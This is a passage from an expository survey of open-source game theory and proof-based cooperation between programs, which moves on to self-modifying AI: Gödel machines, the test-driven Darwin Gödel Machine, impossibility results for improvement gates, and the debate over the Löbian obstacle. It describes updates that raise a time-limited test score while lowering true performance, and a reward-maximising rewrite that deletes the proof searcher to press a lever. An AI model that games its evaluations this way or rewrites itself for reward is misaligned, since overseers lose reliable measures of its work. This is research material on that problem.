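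PrudentBot needs its test against DefectBot, or some other test of how its opponent treats other agents, to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only what its opponent does to it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. In such a match PA also proves that FairBot cooperates, so the agent can't distinguish it from CooperateBot, which differs only in how it treats others.

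### Why there is no best agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to avoiding this problem by considering only modal agents, which can't react to the text of X.

A modal agent can punish another for good behaviour elsewhere. TrollBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1. To do better against TrollBot, they would have to cooperate with DefectBot and get 0 against it. More generally, if two modal agents act differently towards any modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

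JustBot shows that modal agents can also miss chances to exploit others. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. An agent does best against JustBot by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, which earns it 3. But JustBot and FairBot provably act alike towards everyone, so no modal agent can treat them differently.

The remaining obstacle is that each modal agent can look only a limited number of levels ahead. For each number K, there is an agent called WaitFairBot that defects at every level up to K and then acts like a FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot if K is large enough, because the modal agent's choice settles on defection before WaitFairBot is ready to cooperate.

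One wouldn't expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot unless someone built them to make trouble, and Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one might actually meet. They left open whether a useful definition of "best" exists. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Modal combat* also calls this an open question, though a commenter there thinks the evidence points against any deeply useful definition.

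*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a competitive game in which one player wins and the other loses. For any finite set of modal agents in one role, some modal agent in the other role beats them all. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in modal agents, even if players can choose between agents at random.

### Payor's lemma

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short only because it uses Löb's theorem, whose own proof needs the self-referring sentence L and all three derivability conditions. James Payor found a lemma that can replace it:

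If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

Andrew Critch explains the lemma in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if □x → x holds, meaning that the group cooperates if it can prove that it will. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines, each a theorem of T.

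1. x → (□x → x), a truth of logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't use L or D3. Critch applied the lemma to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Suppose there are three agents, which may use different extensions of PA, and E is the statement "all three cooperate". Each agent cooperates if it can prove "if all three agents can prove E, then E is true". Here □ means "all three can prove". If all three can prove □E → E, then all three cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, E is provable, and everyone cooperates. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that has to prove Löb's theorem first.

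In PA, any cooperation that follows from the lemma also follows from Löb's theorem. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so the proof could stop there and apply the theorem to conclude x.

With two agents, Critch's approach suggests an alternative to FairBot. Let A mean that this agent cooperates and B that its opponent does. The agent cooperates exactly when PA proves □A → B, "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". A comment under the post shows that the agent is unexploitable if PA is sound:

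1. Suppose A. Then PA proves □A → B.
2. By D3, PA proves that it has this proof. The agent cooperates whenever the proof exists, so PA also proves A.
3. By D3 again, PA proves □A.
4. From the proofs of □A → B and □A, PA proves B.

Another commenter worried that the agents could cooperate for a bad reason. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so an agent that could prove that its own cooperation is unprovable would cooperate whatever its opponent did. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this, so the problem doesn't arise in the basic model. It could arise if □ covered only proofs up to a certain length, because PA can sometimes prove that no short proof exists.

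Another comment proves the lemma with a Kripke frame, a collection of "worlds" in which □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it points to. The levels in the table form a simple Kripke frame in which each level points to all the lower ones. Suppose the hypothesis holds at every world, but x is false at some world u.

1. By the hypothesis, □(□x → x) is false at u. So u points to a world v where □x is true and x is false.
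2. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v points to a world w where x is false.
3. But □x is true at v, so x must be true at w, which is a contradiction.

The argument goes only two worlds deep. We can read v as the agent imagining what happens if cooperation is provable, and w as a second act of imagining within the first. The corresponding argument for Löb's theorem has to continue down to level 0. If □x → x holds everywhere and x is false at one level, then x is false at some lower level, and so on down to level 0. But □x is automatically true at level 0, so x must be true there, which is a contradiction.

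Payor's lemma needs only D1 and D2, so it holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any logic of the box that has counterparts of those two conditions, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) notes. This could matter for agents that act on probabilities, because Löb's theorem fails for them. *Comparing Payor & Löb* considers the lemma a more promising basis for cooperation between such agents, but doesn't find a general decision rule for them.

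## Does this cooperation survive limits on computation?

No real computer can run FairBot. FairBot defects if PA doesn't prove that its opponent cooperates, but there are infinitely many possible proofs, and no program can always determine that none of them works. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and the simplest rule is to stop after checking every string of up to k characters.

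*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the resulting program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The outcome can depend on k. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, but with a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

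If k is large enough, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, and after five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that both searches would fail. Each copy seems to need a proof that the other has a proof that the first has a proof, and so on, which no finite proof could contain.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

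Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but the theorem is false when proofs are limited to a fixed length. Suppose T is consistent, and let k be any length. There are finitely many strings of up to k characters, so T can prove case by case that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. T therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most k characters, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held with this limit, T would also prove 0 = 1.

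The usual derivation fails at D3, the condition that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. A proof of φ may fit within the limit even if the proof that φ is provable doesn't.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, solved this by considering all limits at once. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows fast enough with k. Suppose T proves

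"for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)".

Then, for some number K, T proves "p(k) for every k above K". The counterexample no longer works, because T would need a single proof that rules out short proofs of 0 = 1 for every k, and so would prove its own consistency.

The theorem makes four assumptions about T:

- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k with about log k symbols, as binary notation does. A trillion takes 40 binary digits. In PA's own notation it takes a trillion dashes, so just naming the limit would use up the whole limit.
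- T allows abbreviations, so a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
- T can verify any proof of n characters with another proof of at most E(n) characters, where E is some computable function.

"Fast enough" means that f(k) eventually outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

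The proof follows the usual one but keeps track of proof lengths. Let f(k) = k and E(n) = 10n. The diagonal lemma gives a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)". The following argument works inside T for large k.

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.
2. Then T can verify this with a proof of at most 10√k characters.
3. Combining both proofs with the definition of L(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about 11√k, plus a multiple of log k for writing the number k. This is less than k.
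4. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) holds.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish L(k). They do so for all large k in a single proof, so the length of that proof is some fixed number N.
6. Applying this general proof to a particular k gives a proof of L(k) with about 2N + log k characters. For large k, this is less than √k.
7. So L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, and p(k) follows by steps 2 to 4.

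If k is a trillion, √k is a million. The argument then works if the general proof has fewer than about 500,000 characters.

Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for every k in a single proof, so the theorem implies that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for every large enough k.

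Critch proved that two different programs with different limits also cooperate once both limits are large enough. Each must cooperate whenever a short enough proof of the other's cooperation exists, and search somewhat further when the other's code is longer. Critch and colleagues show that cooperation can also be probabilistic. If each program cooperates with probability 95% when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability, then both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

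### Programs that defect against themselves

Two copies of CUPOD(k) both defect when k is large, just as their unlimited counterparts do, even though CUPOD looks kinder than DUPOC. If T is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, whereas DUPOC never cooperates with one that defects.

Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations might behave similarly when they open their records to each other. Two firms that cooperate only because neither can predict the other might start to defect, but openness might also start cooperation between firms that only need to be sure of the other side. This is only an analogy, because a firm's staff don't search for proofs in a fixed theory.

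Critch and colleagues also studied two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements:

- CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
- DIMCID(k) defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

CIMCIC cooperates with its own copies and with DUPOC. DIMCID was meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it, and Critch and colleagues gave its cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved that the example is wrong, because DIMCID defects against everyone for large k.

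To see why, suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" also has a short proof, because the first proof refutes its premise. DIMCID finds this second proof and defects. DIMCID therefore defects if there is a short proof that it does, so by the bounded Löb theorem it defects for every large k. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

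One of the ten open problems Critch and colleagues listed was to show that DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates when they play each other. The programs are mirror images, so one would expect them to make opposite choices. But this symmetry doesn't prove the result, because both programs use the same proof checker, and nothing guarantees that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a proof gives another proof of the same length.

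Duclaux and colleagues chose a theory in which swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another proof with the same number of symbols. The theory is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which the swap would leave unchanged, so they built the programs' names out of the two action symbols. The swap then turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

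The outcome then follows in four steps.

1. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it, and CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against it.
2. Each of these statements is the other with the actions swapped. So either both have proofs of at most k symbols, or neither does.
3. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible because the theory is sound.
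4. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

With the payoffs from the last section, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. This holds for every k, not only for large ones.

The table shows what the four programs do when they all have the same large limit. The row program's choice comes first, with C for "cooperates" and D for "defects".

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
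| DUPOC | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| CUPOD | C, D | D, D | Open | D, D |
| CIMCIC | C, C | Open | C, C | D, D |
| DIMCID | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### The computer-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of this in the proof assistant Lean 4. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, and Lean checked every theorem. Readers need to trust Lean and the logic library the work builds on, and to check that ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should, but they don't have to trust the agents or read all the code.

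About 96,000 of the lines concern one assumption. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E(n), the work needed to verify a proof of length n, is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their theory, a polynomial of degree 16. With this bound, the √k in the argument above would be far too large, since its 16th power is k⁸. The argument still works if L(k) refers to much shorter proofs, whose length is some power of log k.

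The weaker bound doesn't guarantee cooperation at limits that a computer could reach. Even (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes 10³². The smallest k at which DUPOC cooperates with itself may be far lower, but the proof shows only that such a k exists. Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem.

### Proving that a search failed

The Lean library settles 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

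Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k) the search fails, so the program cooperates. DUPOC(k) will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that the program cooperates. But a theory with a short contradiction would have short proofs of everything, including that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). DUPOC(k)'s proof must therefore rule out short contradictions in the theory it uses.

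The theory can do this up to any particular length n. The length of the proof must grow at least as fast as some positive power of n, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols are enough. Both programs cooperate if DUPOC's proof fits within its limit; otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3.

Some programs defect even though no proof within the limit shows that they do. One example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and the program defects.

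The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which also has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Without a limit on proof length, it can use a stronger theory for this second test. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limit exists. Duclaux and colleagues answer that it does, and their version uses the same theory and limit for both tests. The answer is only partial, because this version cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copies only if certain proofs of failure are short enough. The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC is open for a similar reason.

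### Simulating instead of proving

A program could also run its opponent's code to find out what the opponent does, but if two programs each start by simulating the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

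When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. With ε at 10%, the chain contains ten programs on average and is certain to end. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and each of the others copies the choice it simulated, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulated choice in place of the opponent's last move.

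To see whether an opponent could do better by defecting, suppose it cooperates with probability x. The copying program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1 point, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

With ε at 10%, this is 1.2 + 0.8x. An opponent that always defects gets 1.2, one that cooperates half the time gets 1.6, and one that always cooperates gets 2. As long as ε is below 1/2, always cooperating is best, so two copying programs are in equilibrium. The copying program is slightly exploitable, though, because it gets 0.9 on average against DefectBot, while DUPOC gets 1.

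Simulation works even on programs nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run the network. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can be more efficient, because one proof can replace a long chain of programs simulating each other.

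The copying program doesn't extend easily to three players. If it simulated both opponents with ε at 10%, each run would start 1.8 new runs on average, so the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program acts at once if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it simulates all the players, giving them the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulation therefore starts closer to the first number below ε, where it must stop. A program that stores its results and never repeats a simulation also has a finite expected running time.

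These programs can see a whole history of simulated rounds, so they can work out who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared random numbers, the programs can reach any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

### Three pirates without shared random numbers

If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing program texts can. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14, unless both others hire a lawyer. The lawyer then enforces an equal split, which leaves each pirate with 9 after the fee.

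Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations. A quarter of the time, an opponent's simulations show only cooperation, so that opponent doesn't detect the risk of defection. The other two pirates draw their random numbers separately, so they can't coordinate their response. If each hires a lawyer whenever his simulations reveal a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, he gets about 10.66. Either way, he gets more than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

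The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's choice changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. In such games the other players don't need to coordinate their punishments, and programs with separate random numbers can sustain cooperation among any number of players.

### What the players need

All these results assume that each program can read its opponent's code and that this is the code that runs. For DUPOC, the code must also be clear enough for a short proof that the opponent will cooperate. If DUPOC can't find a proof within its limit, it defects, even against a program that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can verify. Simulators can handle obscure code, but they need a complete working copy of their opponent, and the opponent mustn't be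 able to tell a simulation from the real game.

Programs that search for proofs also need sound theories. The programs can still use different theories, but if proof length is limited, each theory must have a short enough proof of cooperation.

The searches may take far too long. The simple method tries all strings in alphabetical order, and 100 printable characters form 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on this order. If both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But this helps only if someone has already written a proof that fits the two programs. Critch and colleagues left open whether DUPOC could play itself on an ordinary computer with a better search method. Duclaux and colleagues considered it impractical to run the searches, so they established their outcomes by proving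 what the programs do.

Even with enough computing power, people still have to choose which programs to submit, and mutual defection remains one of the equilibria. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that people who want to cooperate don't have to agree on a method, because DUPOC, CIMCIC, the copying program and a slightly adjusted PrudentBot all cooperate with each other. For DUPOC and the copying program, the proof again uses Löb's theorem. If DUPOC can prove that the copying program cooperates, DUPOC cooperates and the copying program copies it, so by the theorem both cooperate.

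Critch and colleagues go further and argue that an ordinary Nash equilibrium already requires players to know a lot about each other, so they might as well show each other their programs and do better. The argument is persuasive for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It is less helpful to Ann and Bob, who prefer different meeting places. They could submit programs that always meet at the concert or always meet at the match, and reading each other's code doesn't settle which place to choose.

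## Does the obstacle constrain AI systems that modify themselves?

The agents in the earlier sections are toy models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), written ten years before the paper on tiling agents, gives a much fuller design for a program that acts on proofs about itself. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### Gödel machines

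A Gödel machine deals with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, while its proof searcher looks for proofs in a formal theory. The theory's axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its surroundings as far as the designers know them, and the utility it should maximise. The searcher tries to find a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than carrying on as before. When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which can replace any of the old code, including the searcher.

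Carrying on as before includes continuing to search, so the comparison covers any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for another. His theorem assumes that the machine's theory is consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison. Otherwise the theory also needs to be sound, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

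Löb's theorem matters when a rewrite leaves the machine searching for further rewrites. Schmidhuber answers the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive by saying that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful with all later ones taken into account. He is right, but taking them into account makes the proof harder to find. One of his examples of a rewrite that may be easy to justify is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. This may let the machine find its next rewrite sooner, which is an advantage only if that next rewrite is good. The machine can establish that it will have a proof that the next rewrite is good, but to conclude that the rewrite is in fact good, it needs the soundness schema for its own theory. A1 was missing the same step when it considered building A0.

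Other rewrites avoid the problem. If the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever over and over, a short proof may show that it should delete its proof searcher and start pressing at once. The new program never acts on a proof, so the machine doesn't have to trust any later proofs. A rewrite that improves only how the machine deals with the outside world may also be easy to justify, if the same later rewrites would follow with or without it.

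The obstacle can therefore make a Gödel machine reject good rewrites, but it doesn't make the machine dangerous. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by rewrites that the machine can't prove are improvements, because he thinks people couldn't do much about them either. In this case people could, since anyone who believes the theory is sound can see that finding good rewrites sooner is better. Giving the machine axioms about probability lets it compare expected utilities in an uncertain world, but this doesn't help with the obstacle because the machine still acts only on proofs about those utilities.

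### Tests instead of proofs

Nobody managed to build a practical Gödel machine, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version became feasible only with capable agents based on large language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a version by giving up the proofs. It works with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. A coding agent is itself software, so it can edit its own code.

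The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. If the agent is among the best, the system extends the test to 200 tasks in total. The system discards any agent that can no longer edit code and adds every other agent to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

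Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also carried over to a language model that the system hadn't used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best descendant solved 59.5%.

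Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that agents in the full system had become better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad change held back everything after it. The full system's best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

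The system doesn't require agents to have a proof before they act. They also don't have to decide in advance whether to trust their successors, because a fixed program that they can't edit runs the tests and manages the archive. The Löbian obstacle therefore never comes up.

Small errors could again add up over many modifications, which is the risk Yudkowsky wanted proofs to remove. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests miss something important, such as safety, the process could make the fault worse with each generation. They kept the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and found no harmful behaviour. They also assume that an agent that does better on programming tasks will be better at modifying itself.

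Later systems keep the tests but use them for different purposes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. Another system, Hyperagents, lets the agents edit the procedure for making modifications as well.

### No test accepts exactly the improvements

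Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, asked how good such tests could possibly be. They consider a gate, a program that reads the code of the current agent and of a proposed replacement, and always answers "accept" or "reject". Suppose that an agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. A perfect gate would accept every replacement with a higher score than the current agent and reject all others. No such gate exists:

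1. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, so p scores 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. (A program can refer to its own code, as CliqueBot does.)
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

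Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If it gave the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs, another program could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more probable answer, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A procedure that only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any is also impossible. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts.

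A perfect gate does exist if the score counts only outputs that arrive within a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can run every candidate up to the step limit and compare the scores. The program q no longer defeats the gate, because q would have to run the gate to find out what it decides, and that takes longer than the step limit, since the gate itself runs candidates for that many steps. So q runs out of time and scores 0.

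But the gate is now perfect only for the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score. Here is their construction with ten tasks, where the true score counts every task the agent eventually solves.

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
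| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another that the agent was already solving too slowly to get credit for, so the gate registers only the gain. This could happen in any system that tests agents under a time limit, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, even without a program designed to exploit the gate. The example is contrived, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur in practice. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the program proposing the updates adapted to the timing of the longer tests.

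A gate can also require a proof with each proposal, as a Gödel machine does. If its theory is sound, it accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. To prove that q is better than p, the gate may need a proof that p runs forever, and no theory of this kind can prove every true claim that a program runs forever.

### How this differs from Löb's theorem

Moser and colleagues present their work as translating problems like the Löbian obstacle into the language of machine learning. Their result and the Löbian obstacle both use self-reference, but they limit different things.

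The theorem about gates is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. A gate can work within this limit by rejecting any program it can't verify. A1 already does that and still can't approve A0, even though A0 is the only program it has to judge, A1 understands its code completely, and nobody designed it to fool A1. A1 lacks a proof that its own theory can be trusted. It could approve A0 if A1 used T+1 and A0 used T, but no extra axioms would let a gate judge every program correctly.

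Confusing the Löbian obstacle with Rice's theorem makes the obstacle look easier to avoid than it is. Researchers who analyse software have many ways of coping with Rice's theorem, and one of the first critics of MIRI's work on the obstacle based an argument on the success of these methods.

### The dispute over relevance

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI argued in a forum post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, that important theoretical results often go undiscovered for decades although nothing stands in the way. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and software verification, replied in the comments that the Löbian obstacle was a misguided choice of problem. He argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough in spite of Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. He also pointed out that software tools routinely prove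 facts about programs, although no tool can do this for every program. When a tool can't settle a question, it returns "unsure", and an AI that got this result could propose a modification that was easier to verify.

Fallenstein replied that this second example was about undecidability, which had never been the concern. The designers of a self-improving AI can't inspect its millionth version, so they must rely on a general argument that every version builds only successors it has proved safe. The AI should be able to use that argument too, but Löb's theorem prevents this. As for people, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to make billions of changes to itself. If it used ordinary human judgement, it would either end up with different values or stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change.

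Steinhardt still expected that some kind of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to formal logic would turn out to be safe enough. He mainly objected that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could yet write down an AI of that kind.

The post had praised Paul Christiano's work on probabilistic logic, but he thought it exaggerated the importance of his result. He still defended the topic, since no formal framework could yet express the idea that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality.

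Christiano was more sceptical that the obstacle constrains self-modification in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital. He argued that an agent that estimates things as well as people do can estimate how good a given successor would be, like anything else. People trust themselves as far as their record justifies, not because of an axiom, and they treat their own opinions as evidence that new considerations can outweigh. For example, if you learn that you give 49% probability to the sentence "I give this sentence less than 50%", you then know that the sentence is true, so you change your mind.

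Christiano also thought that talk of billions of modifications was misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then its makers would have better methods for checking the next one. If each of ten changes had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the total risk would be about 1%, compared with 63% for Yudkowsky's thousand changes. This is a good reply to the argument from accumulating risk if the risk of each large change is that small. Christiano's more general argument assumes an agent that already has good judgement and shares our values, whereas MIRI wanted to know how to build such an agent and be sure they had succeeded.

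### The 2016 review

The same disagreement came up in 2016, when Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess several of MIRI's papers, including Fallenstein and Kumar's work on reflection in HOL. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. More tentatively, it concluded that this line of research would do little to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other work it could fund. The advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

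Steinhardt and Christiano were two of the four advisers, so the review isn't wholly independent of the earlier debate. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper fared better than the others. Its outside reviewer found it technically impressive but noted that it didn't verify any actual program that updates itself.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied for MIRI to an adviser who had written that the obstacle probably wouldn't affect agents that judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this. He said that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, and that it used logic because this was the best available tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and so for studying how a reasoner could think reliably about long calculations, including its own.

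Another adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. This is persuasive only if the heuristic approximates a theorem prover. It might approximate something like a logical inductor, which can come to trust its later beliefs without a soundness schema. But Soares was right that self-reference can also cause trouble for agents that don't act only on proofs. In the troll bridge problem, an agent that weighed probabilities still refused to cross because of a Löbian argument.

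One reviewer suggested giving agents a long but finite series of stronger theories. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but said that MIRI saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning and wanted to understand that gap, rather than get such agents running by picking a large number of theories.

By this point the two sides hardly disagreed about whether Löb's theorem would block real systems. Soares thought the real disagreements were about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Löb's theorem can't settle either question. So far, systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine have developed as the critics expected, through tests and without that understanding. Demski, too, has since given up on the proof-based approach to successors.

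### When proofs become cheap

One practical objection to proof-based agents has weakened. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues wrote that proving most modifications beneficial was impossible in practice, but AI agents now write enormous proofs that a computer can check. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math describes its computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

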